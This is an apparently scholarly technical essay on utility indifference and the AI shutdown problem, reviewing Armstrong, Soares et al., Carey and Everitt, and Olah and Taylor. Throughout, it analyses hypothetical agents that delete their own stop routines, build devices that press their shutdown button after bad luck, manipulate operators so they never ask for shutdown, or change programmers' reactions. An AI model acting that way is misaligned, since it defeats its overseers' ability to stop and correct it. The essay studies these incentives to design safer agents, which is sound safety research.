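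The designers again put a random gate on the signal. It almost always lets the signal through, and if it blocks the signal, it does so permanently and the agent keeps its old goal. In *Proper value learning through indifference*, the chance of blocking is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. Writing U_S for the new function, which in our case rewards shutting down, the rule is:

- Before the signal arrives, U = U_N + C.
- Once it gets through, U = U_S − E[U_S | change] + E[U_N | no change] + C.

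C is the running total of compensation for any earlier changes of goal. "Change" means the gate lets the signal through, and "no change" means the gate blocks it. With the usual numbers, the agent loses the 1 point it expects from U_S and gains the 10 it would have expected from U_N, so its expected total stays at 10. The gate ensures that "what the agent would have achieved with its old goal" refers to something that could really happen. The utilities must also be bounded, or at least the agent must be able to produce only a bounded amount of utility.

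*Proper value learning through indifference* first tries a slightly different formula, which subtracts the expected value of the *old* function after the change, and shows why it fails. Suppose the new function is U_N minus 10. The agent will behave as before, so the old function has the same expected value with or without the change, and the two terms cancel. This leaves the agent's score 10 points lower, so it would resist the change. Subtracting the expected value of the new function instead removes this loss, because that expectation is also 10 points lower.

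Theorem 4.1 in Armstrong's 2015 paper states that an agent with the final rule acts purely as a U_N-maximizer before the transition and purely as a U_S-maximizer afterwards, and gains nothing by blocking or encouraging the transition. Armstrong proved it by way of three lemmas, each about a choice that might tempt the agent:

- **Choosing the next goal.** Suppose the agent can decide, at no cost to U_N, whether its next function will be U_S or some other function. Whichever it chooses, the rule subtracts exactly what the agent expects that function to yield, so both contribute zero and the agent doesn't care.
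- **Preparing for the next goal.** If an action raises the expected value of U_S by 4, it raises the amount subtracted by 4 too. The agent gains nothing by preparing, which is one source of its neglect of its shutdown mechanism.
- **Timing.** Suppose the agent can earn 3 points of U_N now or wait and earn 5, but knows that its goal will have changed before the 5 points become available. It waits. The payment depends on what it would have achieved if it had kept U_N, and that is 5 if it waits and 3 if it doesn't. In practice the gate lets the signal through, and the agent, now following U_S, never collects the 5 points.

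The timing case is a good test of the theorem's claim. An ordinary planner would take the 3 points, but this agent declines them because it plans as if it will keep its present goal forever.

The agent accepts a change of goal only if it comes by the route its designers specified. It gets no compensating utility for any other change, so it still has a reason to resist one. Armstrong counted this as an advantage, because designers would not want the agent to let a thief rewrite its values.

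Armstrong and O'Rourke restated the rule for agents that act over many steps. Just after the changeover, the agent receives a corrective reward equal to the most it could still have expected under the old reward function, minus what it expects under the new one. They applied this rule to the robot that gave everybody a wristband so that it could sell more drinks. If the changeover comes between the door and the bar, the correction cancels whatever the robot would gain at the bar from the extra wristbands. The robot therefore goes back to giving wristbands only to people who look old enough, and at the bar it still serves anyone who has one.

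### The correction term in *Corrigibility*

Soares and colleagues put the payment into their three-step model. They left out the random gate and compensated the agent for the press itself. They also allowed the observation to contain other information and let U_S be any function that rewards shutdown. For example, it could penalize an agent that had earlier built a machine nobody could switch off. The combined function is:

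- If nobody has pressed the button, U(a₁, o, a₂) = U_N(a₁, o, a₂).
- If someone has pressed it, U(a₁, o, a₂) = U_S(a₁, o, a₂) + f(a₁).

The correction term, f, depends on the agent's first action:

f(a₁) = E[U_N | no press; a₁] − E[U_S | press; a₁].

The first part is a bonus that replaces what the agent would have expected without a press, so it has no reason to prevent one. The second is a penalty that subtracts what it expects from U_S, so it has no reason to cause one. If U_N is worth 10 and U_S is worth 1, f is 9 and the total after a press is 1 + 9 = 10.

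The definition looks circular. To calculate f, we need to know what the agent will do in its second action. That depends on U, and U contains f. But by the time the agent chooses a₂, its first action is in the past and f(a₁) is a fixed number. Adding the same number to the score of every available option doesn't change which is best. We can therefore calculate everything in order:

1. For each observation that includes a press, find the second action that maximizes U_S.
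2. For each observation without a press, find the second action that maximizes U_N.
3. Use these choices to work out the two expected values for each first action, and subtract one from the other to get f(a₁).
4. Choose the first action with the highest expected U.

The next table applies this to the three actions from the earlier example and to the destructive provocation that a fixed payoff of 12 made attractive.

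| First action | Value of U_N without a press | Chance of a press | Value of U_S after a press | f | Total after a press | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 10 | 0.5 | 1 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Prevention | 9 | 0.1 | 1 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| Provocation | 9 | 0.9 | 1 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| Destructive provocation | −100 | 0.999 | 1 | −101 | −100 | −100 |

The chance of a press no longer affects the expected score. The destructive action now ranks last, because it lowers the payment after a press along with the value of the work. If the agent wins the lottery and its default action becomes worth 20, f rises to 19, so the expected score is still the same with or without a press.

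### Proofs of the three theorems

**By Theorem 3, after a press, the agent chooses its second action exactly as a U_S-maximizer would.** It then maximizes U_S(a₁, o, a₂) + f(a₁), and since f(a₁) is the same for every a₂, the best choice is whichever a₂ maximizes U_S.

**Theorem 4: the agent prefers whichever first action has the higher expected U_N in the cases without a press.** Write v_N(a) for E[U_N | no press; a]. If nobody presses the button, U equals U_N, so the expected score of action a in those cases is v_N(a). If somebody does, the expected score is

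E[U_S | press; a] + f(a) = E[U_S | press; a] + v_N(a) − E[U_S | press; a] = v_N(a).

Let p be the chance of a press after a. Then

E[U; a] = (1 − p) · v_N(a) + p · v_N(a) = v_N(a).

So if v_N(a) is greater than v_N(b), the agent prefers a to b, regardless of how the actions affect the chance of a press. The term d(v − c), which could make prevention worthwhile under a fixed payoff, no longer appears. An action that lowers v_N by k lowers the expected score by k, however small k is.

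**Theorem 5: The agent chooses its first action as a U_N-maximizer would if it were sure that nobody will press the button. If nobody does, the agent also chooses its second action as a U_N-maximizer would.** A U_N-maximizer that is sure nobody will press the button uses probabilities conditional on no press, so it ranks first actions by v_N. By Theorem 4, the agent ranks them the same way. The second half holds because U is defined to equal U_N when nobody presses the button.

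Together, the theorems show that the agent obeys a button press, gives up nothing to make a press more or less likely, and otherwise pursues U_N. This satisfies the first requirement and, on one reading, the fifth. The second and third also appear to be satisfied, but Theorem 4 leaves open whether the agent can raise v_N by arranging *when* the press happens. The fourth requirement fails because v_N does not depend on how well a shutdown would go.

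The formula also leaves f undefined for any first action that makes a press certain, because there are no cases without a press to average over. Armstrong's random gate would help here. In a model with more than three steps, the designers need a bonus and a penalty for every partial history.

A later formal study, *Human Control* (2023), lists assumptions under which utility indifference guarantees a weak form of obedience to shutdown instructions. Indifference must be enough to ensure that the human stays vigilant and can still shut down the agent and any subagents. The agent must be able to obey however it behaved earlier, must assign every possible instruction a nonzero probability, and must lose nothing by being cautious. The assumption about earlier behaviour is demanding because an indifferent agent has no incentive to preserve its ability to obey.

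### Changing values and leaving beliefs alone

All three versions make the agent behave, before the event, as if the event could not happen. Armstrong gave two reasons against getting the same behaviour by making the agent believe that nobody will ever press the button. "The button will never be pressed" is complicated to define in basic terms, and giving false beliefs to a potential superintelligence could have unpredictable and dangerous effects. He added in *Utility vs Probability* that the beliefs might not be stable. A capable agent might notice the evidence against them.

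The same post shows how a change in utilities can have the same effect on a choice as a change in beliefs. Suppose event X has a 50 per cent chance of happening and the agent can't affect it. Action A beats action B by 3 points if X happens and loses by 4 if it doesn't, so B is ahead by half a point on average. Now double all the utilities in the worlds where X happens. A's lead there grows to 6, and A is ahead by 1 point on average. Doubling the odds of X instead would have led to the same choice. The chances become 2/3 and 1/3, and A is ahead by 2 − 4/3, or 2/3 of a point.

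Multiplying the utilities in the X worlds by zero is the extreme case. The agent then can't make those worlds better or worse, so it plans entirely for the others. Armstrong and O'Rourke proved that an agent whose reward is constant whenever some event happens behaves exactly like one that thinks the event impossible, provided that its actions can't change the event's probability. If they can, the size of the constant matters, and the designers need the subtraction and addition in each version to make the two cases equal in expectation.

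Armstrong's rule gives a successful shutdown the value of a failed one, so the agent acts as if shutdowns always fail. If the designers instead gave a failed shutdown the value of a successful one, the agent would act as if shutdowns always succeed. Armstrong suggested using his original rule for oracles, AI systems that only answer questions. If a random process has a tiny chance of erasing each answer before anyone reads it, the designers can give worlds where the answer is read the value of worlds where it is erased. The oracle then has no motive to manipulate its readers.

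Armstrong's preference for changing the agent's values rather than its beliefs seems right, but it solves only part of the problem. An indifferent agent knows that a press is likely and can say so if asked. When the button is pressed, the agent recognizes this and switches to U_S, whereas an agent that had given a press zero probability would have observed something it considered impossible. Until then, the two agents make the same decisions. If acting on the wrong odds is dangerous, for example because it leads to accepting terrible bets, then correct beliefs don't protect the indifferent agent.

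### How the versions differ

| | Armstrong's 2010 adjustment | Armstrong's 2015 rule | The correction term in *Corrigibility* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event that brings the payment | A random event lets the shutdown signal through | A random gate lets the signal to change goals through | Somebody presses the button |
| Baseline for the payment | The same history, with the signal blocked | The signal fails and the agent keeps U_N for good | Nobody presses the button |
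| Separate payment for | Each history up to the random event | Each change of goal, at the time it happens | Each first action |
| Goal after the event | Still U_N, but the explosives stop the agent | U_S | U_S |
| Can the agent affect the event's probability? | No, by design | No, if the gate is truly random | Yes |
| Before the event, the agent acts as if | The signal will always fail | Its goal will never change | Nobody will press the button |

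The choice of baseline makes the largest difference. In the 2010 version, the two worlds being compared have the same history until a random event separates them. In *Corrigibility*, the cases with and without a press can differ in any way that affects whether people press the button, including ways the agent has arranged. If the agent ensures that the button is pressed whenever it has bad luck, only lucky cases remain in the baseline and its compensation rises. The agent can't do this when the separating event is truly random, because it can't make that event depend on its luck.

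## Why an indifferent agent does not protect its shutdown mechanism

An agent with the correction term, f, gives up nothing to keep people from pressing its shutdown button, but it also gives up nothing to keep the button working. Soares and colleagues illustrated this with an agent that has to write the software for the heavy machinery on a construction project. The agent could write the software so that the machines halt safely when someone presses the button, but it won't, because that would take a little programming time and computing power.

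Suppose that machinery without a stop function is worth 10 under U_N. Writing the function delays the project slightly, so machinery with one is worth 9.99. After a press, U_S gives 0 if everything halts and −1,000 if the cranes and excavators keep running without the agent. For each option, f is its value under U_N without a press minus its value under U_S after a press.

| Machinery | U_N without a press | U_S after a press | f | Total after a press | Expected score |
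|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No stop function | 10 | −1,000 | 1,010 | 10 | 10 |
| Stop function | 9.99 | 0 | 9.99 | 9.99 | 9.99 |

The agent leaves out the stop function whether the chance of a press is one in a million or 99 per cent. Making U_S penalize runaway machinery more heavily doesn't help either, because f grows to offset the penalty. If U_S scored runaway machinery at minus a billion, f would be a billion and ten.

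The correction term f removes both the agent's motive to write the stop function and its motive to prevent a press. Without f, the agent would lose 1,000 points if machinery ran away after a press, so it would write the stop function if it thought the chance of a press was above about 1 in 100,000. But it would also have a strong reason to prevent the press, because a press would reduce its score from 9.99 points to 0.

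### Theorem 6

The general result compares a careless first action, a, with a careful one, b. Write v_N(a) for the expected value of U_N if nobody presses the button, as before, and v_S(a) for the expected value of U_S if somebody does. Suppose the careless action is slightly better for the task and worse for shutdown:

ε = v_N(a) − v_N(b) > 0
δ = v_S(b) − v_S(a) > 0.

By Theorem 6, the agent prefers a, no matter how small ε is or how large δ is. This follows directly from Theorem 4, by which the expected score of any first action is just v_N. The two scores therefore differ by ε, regardless of δ.

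We can see where δ goes by writing out the case in which somebody presses the button. The careless action loses δ under U_S, but its correction term is larger by ε + δ:

[v_S(a) + f(a)] − [v_S(b) + f(b)] = −δ + (ε + δ) = ε.

Soares and colleagues applied the theorem to any hardware the agent acquires, any process it starts and any change it makes to its own source code. A plain U_N-maximizer deletes its stop routine because shutdown would interfere with its goal. An indifferent agent has no such motive and judges the routine only by how it affects ordinary work. It will delete the routine to free a little memory. If deletion saves nothing, it has no preference between deleting the routine and keeping it. If a stop routine helps with the task, perhaps by preventing accidents on the site, the agent installs one.

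Theorem 3 still holds, so after the button is pressed, the agent tries to halt the machines as hard as any U_S-maximizer would, but by then it may be unable to.

### How the correction term refunds the damage

The problem is that half of f subtracts the agent's expected U_S. If the agent damages its shutdown mechanism, its expected U_S falls by 1,000 points, so f subtracts 1,000 points less, which cancels the loss. The other half of f adds the 0.01 the agent saved on programming, so the agent scores higher even if somebody presses the button. Similarly, an owner whose fire insurance covers every loss in full has no financial reason to buy a smoke alarm.

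Designers might try dropping the −v_S(a) term, which compensates the agent for a poor shutdown. After a press, the agent would then receive U_S plus v_N(a), so with a chance p of a press its expected score would be v_N(a) + p × v_S(a). As long as U_S gives 0 for a perfect shutdown and less for anything else, this agent has no reason to seek a press, and it has a reason to protect its stop function. Unfortunately, unless its shutdown is flawless, it also has a reason to reduce p. Suppose the stop function fails once in a hundred times, so that v_S is −10, and the chance of a press is 10 per cent. The agent's expected score is 9.99 − 1, or 8.99, and it would give up almost a whole point of work to keep people away from the button.

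Arbital credits the objection to Yudkowsky and Fallenstein, and derives from it the rule never to put a minus sign in front of a utility function. It also describes a dilemma in designing an agent that makes a series of choices. If the agent judges the future by today's correction, it will disapprove of its later selves, which will use different corrections. If its utility function already includes the later corrections, every policy that harms shutdown earns a larger bonus. The agent then behaves as if U_N were its entire utility function, and if it can modify itself, it won't keep the shutdown function.

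### How much work obedience should cost

A better formula for f would not remove the difficulty, because the fourth requirement, on obedient successors, conflicts with the fifth, on otherwise maximizing U_N. If "otherwise" means "until somebody presses the button", the agent must act exactly like a U_N-maximizer while building the machinery, and a U_N-maximizer chooses a U_N of 10 over 9.99. Soares and colleagues described the two requirements as directly opposed on this reading.

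On a looser reading, the agent first spends resources on making its successors obedient, then maximizes U_N with what is left. The paper leaves open how much time and effort the agent should spend on this, but rules out "at all costs", because an agent with that priority could use up valuable resources checking and rechecking that it would shut down if asked. If each inspection of the stop function removes nine-tenths of the remaining chance of a fault, the chance falls from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, then to 0.01 per cent, but never reaches zero. Another inspection therefore always takes priority over starting the building.

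Some rate of exchange between the two functions seems unavoidable. In the construction example, a very low rate would be enough. If the agent ranked first actions by v_N plus 0.01% of v_S, it would accept a loss of up to 0.1 points to avoid the −1,000, which is ten times the loss from including the stop function. But U_N and U_S have no common unit, and a rate that works on one site may be far too low on another, where skipping the stop function saves 5 points. Engineers routinely settle trade-offs between safety and output, so I would not call the two requirements irreconcilable, but the fifth needs an exchange rate that nobody has supplied.

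The scores of 0 and −1,000 also assume that somebody has defined a safe halt. Stopping the agent's machines the moment the signal arrives may endanger people nearby, but if the agent has to dismantle everything it has started to build, parts of the agent must keep running for hours or days. Soares and colleagues raised both possibilities without choosing between them.

### Armstrong's replies

In his own 2015 paper, Armstrong answered some of the criticisms in *Corrigibility*. He conceded that an indifferent AI has no motive to protect the button and may dismantle it for raw materials, so designers would have to combine indifference with "more active measures". He still thought it very valuable that the AI would have no motive to attack a key vulnerability.

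He also accepted that the agent will sacrifice anything it may value in the future for a tiny gain now. He called this "a feature of the setup, not a bug", because indifference requires it, though he allowed that it may be undesirable. He suggested that "a small tweak", which he didn't specify, might resolve the problems in *Corrigibility*, including subagents that lack the value-updating component.

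Armstrong is right that indifference keeps the agent from valuing its stop function. Suppose a utility function equals U_N when nobody presses the button, and every first action a has the same expected score with a press as without one. The expected score without a press is v_N(a), so the expected score with a press must also be v_N(a), whatever U_S contains. To make the agent value its stop function, designers would have to relax the indifference or change the score in the unpressed case as well. They could do the latter by deducting points as soon as the agent builds unstoppable machinery, but the 2015 paper had already found that penalty unsatisfactory.

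*Corrigibility* describes Armstrong's version more favourably, stating that it "averts this particular failure mode" but still leads the agent to take bad gambles. His published formulas don't support the first claim for the construction site, because his rule for changing goals compensates the agent for a loss under U_S in the same way. After the change, machinery without a stop function scores −1,000 + 1,000 + 10 = 10, and machinery with one scores 0 − 0 + 9.99 = 9.99, so the agent still omits the stop function.

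The detonator version has no U_S but gives the same result. Before the random event, the AI ranks its options by their U_N value if the signal fails, and the unstoppable machinery again scores 10 against 9.99. If the signal gets through, the explosives destroy the AI but the cranes keep running. Even if U_N counts the runaway cranes as a loss of 1,000, the compensation rises by 1,000 to cancel it. Armstrong also gave a simpler formula, which assigns each world where the signal gets through the score of an otherwise identical world where it fails, so damage after a shutdown does not affect the score.

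The detonator version has the advantage that the explosives belong to the humans, so stopping the original AI doesn't depend on software the AI wrote. But this gives the AI no reason to build machines that stop. The favourable remark cites Armstrong's paper as forthcoming, under a slightly different title, so it may refer to an earlier draft.

### When indifference is enough

In *Human Control*, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt worked out what must be true for indifference to keep a human safe. Their running example is a highly capable chatbot trained to maximize the time people spend talking to it. The chatbot might steer the conversation to keep the user from asking it to stop, or open a new chat window after the user asks.

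Their model resembles the three-step model, with two additions. The human has their own utility function, on which 0 is neutral, and the agent's decision to obey is separate from the shutdown itself. A shutdown counts only if all subagents stop too, so an agent that switches itself off while its cranes keep moving has not shut down.

Carey and Everitt call an agent "shutdown instructable" if it meets three conditions:

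- It is obedient. If the human requested a shutdown, for whatever reason, the agent and its subagents would shut down with probability 1.
- It ensures vigilance. A human is vigilant if they request a shutdown whenever, given what they know, they would be better off with the agent shut down than with it running. They may also ask more often than they need to, and a person who always asks is vigilant.
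- It is cautious. Shutting it down would leave the human with an expected utility of at least 0.

Without caution, an agent could obey every request and keep the human well informed, but still make itself so indispensable that a vigilant human never asks it to stop.

If all three conditions hold, the human's expected utility is at least 0. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) gives the full proof. When shutdown is better for the human, a vigilant human asks for it and an obedient agent shuts down, so the human gets the value of a shutdown. When shutdown isn't better, letting the agent continue is at least as good. On average, then, the human does at least as well as if the agent always shut down, and the caution condition ensures that always shutting down has an expected utility of at least 0.

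These conditions are easier to test than the five requirements because they concern what the agent does rather than its incentives, but they permit some manipulation. *Human Control* gives the example of an agent that cures cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. A vigilant human need not stop it, because the benefit outweighs the harm.

Proposition 16 of the paper gives exact form to the assumptions mentioned earlier, under which indifference produces a weakly shutdown instructable agent. Such an agent must obey every request that actually occurs but not every one that might have. Call a first decision "task-optimal" if it maximizes the expected value of U_N given that no shutdown request comes, as an indifferent agent's does. Apart from the assumptions about probabilities and caution, the proposition has two conditions:

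1. Every policy with a task-optimal first decision ensures that the human is vigilant.
2. After every task-optimal first decision, the agent can still choose a second decision that obeys any request.

The designers then set U_S to subtract k points if the agent fails to shut down after a request. The proposition guarantees that some k is large enough.

In the proof, k makes obedience worthwhile at the second decision, provided that obedience is still possible. It has no influence on the first decision, because f cancels it there. The construction site violates the second condition because the best choice for the task is machinery that nothing can stop, and raising k from a thousand to a million does not change that choice. The first condition is even more demanding, since it assumes that pursuing the task will happen to leave the human informed and alert.

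### An operator who fails to ask

In Carey and Everitt's counterexample, the first condition fails even though the machinery works perfectly. An AI system decides whether to manipulate its operator, and later whether to shut down. The operator is equally likely to want it running or off. Without manipulation, they request a shutdown exactly when they want one, but after manipulation, an operator who wants a shutdown requests it only half the time. U_N gives the system 1 point for running and a bonus, γ, for manipulating. U_S deducts 1 point if the system is still running.

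An indifferent system chooses its first action as if no shutdown request will come. Manipulating the operator scores 1 + γ and leaving them alone scores 1, so the system manipulates, however small γ is. It then obeys every shutdown request it receives, but in a quarter of all cases the operator wants it off and doesn't ask. *Human Control* puts the operator's expected utility at −1/4, which is worse than the 0 they would get from a system that always shuts down.

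The formulas in the example contain errors, which Carey repeats in his thesis. As printed, they make running the system worth −1 to an operator who wants it to run and −4 to one who doesn't, so even the operator who wants it to run would be better off with a shutdown. Swapping the 3 and the 4 in the utility formula changes these values to 1 and −3, which gives the stated result: 1/2 × 1 − 1/4 × 3 = −1/4. The "and" and "or" in the rule for the operator's request also need to be swapped. With the corrected values, a system that left the operator alone and obeyed would be worth 1/2 to them.

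The system in this example manipulates people to get the bonus, not to avoid a shutdown, much as a chatbot might flatter its users because flattery keeps them talking. It therefore satisfies the second requirement, which forbids only an incentive to prevent the press, but the operator still loses the protection of the button. A harsher U_S would not help, because U_S applies only after a request, and here the request never comes.

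Carey and Everitt propose maximizing the task function with obedience, vigilance and caution as hard constraints. If any policy satisfies all three, the result is shutdown instructable by definition. The main obstacle, as they acknowledge, is that vigilance and caution are defined by the human's true utility function, and designers who had that function could simply give it to the agent. They hope that other methods can approximate the constraints, for example by having AI advisers debate a plan's merits or by favouring actions with small or reversible effects. Obedience doesn't depend on the human's values, but requiring it with probability 1 comes close to making the agent put preserving shutdown above everything else. If the agent can't be certain that every crane will stop, the constraint forbids it to build any.

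## Why an indifferent agent arranges to be shut down after bad luck, and the attempted repairs

By Theorem 4, an agent with the correction term f ranks its first actions by v_N, the value it expects from U_N in the cases where nobody presses the button. It can raise v_N by doing better work or by changing which cases end without a press. If it arranges for the button to be pressed whenever its luck is bad, v_N averages over only the lucky cases.

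### The coin and the arm

Soares and colleagues showed this with a coin toss that the agent can't influence. U_N is 10 if the coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. The agent can just watch the toss, or it can first build an arm that presses the shutdown button on tails. Nobody else will press the button, and a shutdown is worth 1 under U_S.

| Coin | Score if the agent watches | Score if it builds the arm |
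|---|---|---|
| Heads | 10 | 10 |
| Tails | 0 | 1 + 9 = 10, after a press |
| Expected score | 5 | 10 |

The 9 points on tails come from f. Once the arm exists, an unpressed button means that the coin has landed heads:

p(heads | no press; arm) = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0) = 1.

So v_N is 10 for the arm, and f is 10 − 1 = 9. The coin still lands tails half the time, but when it does, the agent receives compensation for missing a result of 10 that it was never going to get. The agent would give up any amount of work worth less than 5 points to have the arm.

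A lottery can make the distortion arbitrarily large. Suppose ordinary work is worth 10, and a ticket has one chance in ten million of winning a prize worth a million. The agent buys the ticket and builds a device that presses the shutdown button unless the ticket wins. The ticket wins in every case where the button isn't pressed, so the plan scores a million, and the agent prefers it to working. The agent almost always loses and shuts itself down. Arbital calls a button used in this way an "outcome pump", because the agent behaves as if the button could pump good outcomes into the world.

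The agent also has a motive to prevent the button from being pressed after good news. Suppose there is already an arm that presses the button if the coin lands heads. The button then stays unpressed only on tails, so v_N is 0. Removing the arm raises v_N to 5, so the agent removes it, which violates the second requirement. Building the arm that presses on tails violates the third.

Soares and colleagues acknowledged that neither arm does much harm. The danger comes when people take the place of the arm. U_N may be wrong, and something it scores very highly may be what would make the programmers press the button. The agent then has a reason to change the programmers so that they no longer react that way.

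An agent that can't reach its own button might instead commit in advance to doing damage whenever it is unlucky. Suppose it sets up a machine that wrecks the laboratory if the coin lands tails. U_N scores the wreckage at −100, and the programmers respond to it by pressing the button 99 per cent of the time. Tails without a press then has a probability of 0.5 × 0.01, or 0.005, against 0.5 for heads. Heads makes up about 99 per cent of the unpressed cases, so v_N is roughly 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 100, or 8.9, which is more than the 5 points for watching. The agent has to set this up before the toss, because once the coin has landed tails, wrecking the laboratory can no longer improve the average.

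### Managing the news

Soares and colleagues compared this behaviour with evidential decision theory, under which an agent should choose the action it would be happiest to learn it had taken. Suppose a gene causes both a taste for smoking and lung disease, while smoking itself is harmless. An evidential agent may refuse a cigarette because accepting one would be bad news about its genes, even though refusing wouldn't change them. Under causal decision theory, only an action's effects matter, so the agent has no such reason to refuse. The philosopher David Lewis, a defender of the causal theory, complained in 1981 that the evidential theory recommends "an irrational policy of managing the news". Managing the news means acting to make good news more likely under some condition without making the good outcome itself more likely.

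The likeness isn't exact. An ordinary evidential agent with U_N as its whole utility function would give the arm a score of 5, because it would average over both heads and tails. The indifferent agent goes wrong because it averages only over the cases where the button isn't pressed, and its own action determines which cases those are.

A possible repair is for the agent to ask how well things *would* go if nobody pressed the button, instead of how well they go *given that* nobody presses it. Soares and colleagues thought this counterfactual reasoning might work, but left it to future work. They were less hopeful about fixing the agent's neglect of its shutdown mechanism, because that neglect seemed central to the balancing technique.

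### Fixed weights on the two functions

Arbital records a simpler attempt, which drops the compensation and mixes the two utility functions in fixed proportions. Until the press, the agent ranks actions by, for example,

0.75 · E[U_N | no press; a] + 0.25 · E[U_S | press; a].

The agent gains nothing from making a press more or less likely, since the weights stay at 75 and 25 per cent whatever it does. U_S no longer has a minus sign, so the agent also cares how well a shutdown would go. On the construction site, machinery without a stop function scores 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 1,000, or −242.5. Machinery with one scores 0.75 × 9.99, or about 7.5, so the agent writes the stop function. The weights set how much the two functions count relative to each other, which the correction term did not do.

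The rate at which the agent trades U_N against U_S is arbitrary, though. Suppose a fast plan is worth 10 under U_N but would leave a mess worth −20 under U_S, while a slow plan is worth 6 under U_N and would leave no mess. Fixed weights of 0.75 on U_N and 0.25 on U_S give the fast plan 2.5 and the slow plan 4.5, so the agent chooses the slow plan. If the true chance of a press is one in a thousand, the agent gives up 4 units of U_N to avoid a mess that would almost never happen.

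A worse problem is that the agent still manages the news, by arranging for the button to be pressed after bad luck. In Arbital's example, an asteroid has a 99 per cent chance of hitting the Earth. Let U_N be 100 if the Earth escapes and 0 if it doesn't, and let U_S be 10 either way. If the agent does nothing, U_N is worth 1 on average, and the mixture comes to 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 10 = 3.25. If the agent builds a device that presses the button if and only if the asteroid strikes, the Earth escapes whenever the button isn't pressed, and the mixture comes to 0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 10 = 77.5. The agent acts as if the device cut the risk of a strike from 99 to 25 per cent. It would likewise act as if it could give any lottery ticket a 75 per cent chance of winning by having the button pressed whenever the ticket loses.

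### Looking for an action that fits its own probability

The researchers Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor tried to replace the arbitrary weight with the real chance of a press. That chance depends on what the agent does, and what the agent does depends on the weight, so they looked for an action that is consistent with itself. Arbital explains a simplified version before the real one. For a weight q on U_S, the agent finds the action that maximizes

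(1 − q) · E[U_N | no press; a] + q · E[U_S | press; a].

The action is stable if, once the agent chooses it, the chance of a press really is q.

This deals with the arbitrary weight, but it may leave the agent with no stable action. Suppose both functions now score 100 if the Earth escapes and 0 if it doesn't. A device that presses the button if the asteroid strikes makes the chance of a press 99 per cent, while one that presses it if the asteroid misses makes the chance 1 per cent.

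- If the agent starts from a weight of 10 per cent, the device that presses on a strike scores 90 and the other scores 10. It chooses to press on a strike.
- That raises the chance of a press to 99 per cent. With this weight, pressing on a strike scores 1 and pressing on a miss scores 99, so the agent switches.
- The chance of a press is now 1 per cent, and pressing on a strike looks best again, with a score of 99.

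No other action breaks the cycle. When the weight matches the true chance of a press, the formula gives an action its true expected score, which is 1 for any action that can't deflect the asteroid. But at least one of the two devices appears to score 50 or more whatever the weight, so no action can be both stable and best.

This holds only if U_S depends on whether the asteroid strikes. If U_S is 10 regardless, the device that presses the button after a strike is best at every weight below 100 per cent. It is therefore stable at 99 per cent, and the rule selects it, even though choosing it is managing the news.

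### Cutting the button off from its causes

Olah and Taylor's actual proposal used causal counterfactuals. A causal counterfactual tells us what would follow if someone set the button's state from outside and cut off its normal causes. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, do(no press) means holding the button up in this way, and do(press) means holding it down. The agent then maximizes

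(1 − q) · E[U_N | do(no press); a] + q · E[U_S | do(press); a],

and again looks for an action whose chance of a press is q.

The agent now gains nothing from building the arm, so it doesn't. Holding the button up from outside doesn't turn tails into heads, so U_N is worth 5 with or without the arm. The devices for the asteroid fail in the same way.

A stable choice also always exists if the agent has finitely many options and can randomize. Suppose a hasty plan is best when q is below 0.5 but makes the chance of a press 0.9, and a careful plan is best when q is above 0.5 but makes the chance 0.1. Neither plan is stable alone. At 0.5 they tie, so tossing a fair coin between them is stable, because it makes the chance of a press 0.5. In the earlier version, randomizing didn't help, because mixing two actions also changed what the agent could infer about the asteroid from an unpressed button.

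Taylor described a physical arrangement that gives the agent nearly the same incentives without any special operator. A hidden three-sided die decides how the button works:

- With a very small probability, ε, a mechanism keeps the button up, however hard anyone pushes it.
- With the same small probability, a mechanism pushes the button down by itself.
- Otherwise, the button works normally.

The agent sees whether the button goes down but never sees the die. Its utility is w · U_N if the mechanism holds the button up, (1 − w) · U_S if the mechanism pushes it down, and 0 if the button works normally. The designers choose w, the weight on U_N. Setting w close to 1 gives a variant of utility indifference, and setting it to the true chance that the button stays up gives Olah and Taylor's stable rule.

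When w is one half, the agent pursues the average of the two functions until it sees the button, then follows whichever function the button indicates. It has no reason to push or block the button, because physical force doesn't affect the button in the worlds that count. But it has a reason to gather resources early and put off important decisions, since it will soon learn from the button what to use the resources for. It also has a reason to write the stop function for the construction site, because U_S again has a positive weight.

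A comment under *a shutdown problem proposal*, a forum post about a later design, attributes to Soares a version of the 2015 formula with the same operator:

- If nobody presses the button, U = U_N + E[U_S | do(press)].
- If someone does, U = U_S + E[U_N | do(no press)].

Both functions now have plus signs. If the press is independent of the agent's luck, the expected score is v_N + v_S whatever the chance of a press, so this agent writes the stop function too. Read literally, however, the formula doesn't stop the agent from building the arm. Watching the coin scores 5 + 1 = 6. With the arm, heads scores 10 + 1 = 11 and tails scores 1 + 5 = 6, because the compensation on tails is still the average over both sides of the coin. The average score with the arm is therefore 8.5. To bring it down to 6, the average of 11 and 1, the designers would have to calculate the compensation after the toss,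 when U_N is known to be worth 0 on tails. So besides using do( ), the agent must sort worlds by history, as in Armstrong's original method.

### Bad bets

Taylor then raised two objections to the causal version, the second of which came from Yudkowsky. The first is that the agent accepts terrible bets. In ordinary worlds the button goes down when someone pushes it, but in the worlds the agent cares about, the die has already fixed the button's state, so the button has no connection with what anybody wants or does. Another agent with normal beliefs can therefore make money by betting against it.

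Suppose the mechanism holds the button up in one world in a million, and there is a 20 per cent chance that someone will push it. A bookmaker offers the agent this bet: if the button goes down, the bet is off. If it stays up, the agent wins 10 points in case someone pushed it and loses 1 in case nobody did. In the worlds where the mechanism holds the button up, the bet is worth

0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2,

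so the agent accepts. In the ordinary worlds, a push always works, so the agent can never collect. It loses 1 point 80 per cent of the time, and the bet is off the other 20 per cent. After a hundred such bets, it has lost about 80 points.

This matters even if nobody offers the agent a bet. A button that has stayed up is strong evidence that the operators didn't try to stop the agent. With these numbers, the true chance that someone pushed it and failed is about one in four million, but the agent plans as if it were still one in five and could waste a lot of effort as a result. Arbital reports a similar suspicion that the agent may misbehave because it gives the actual world little or no weight.

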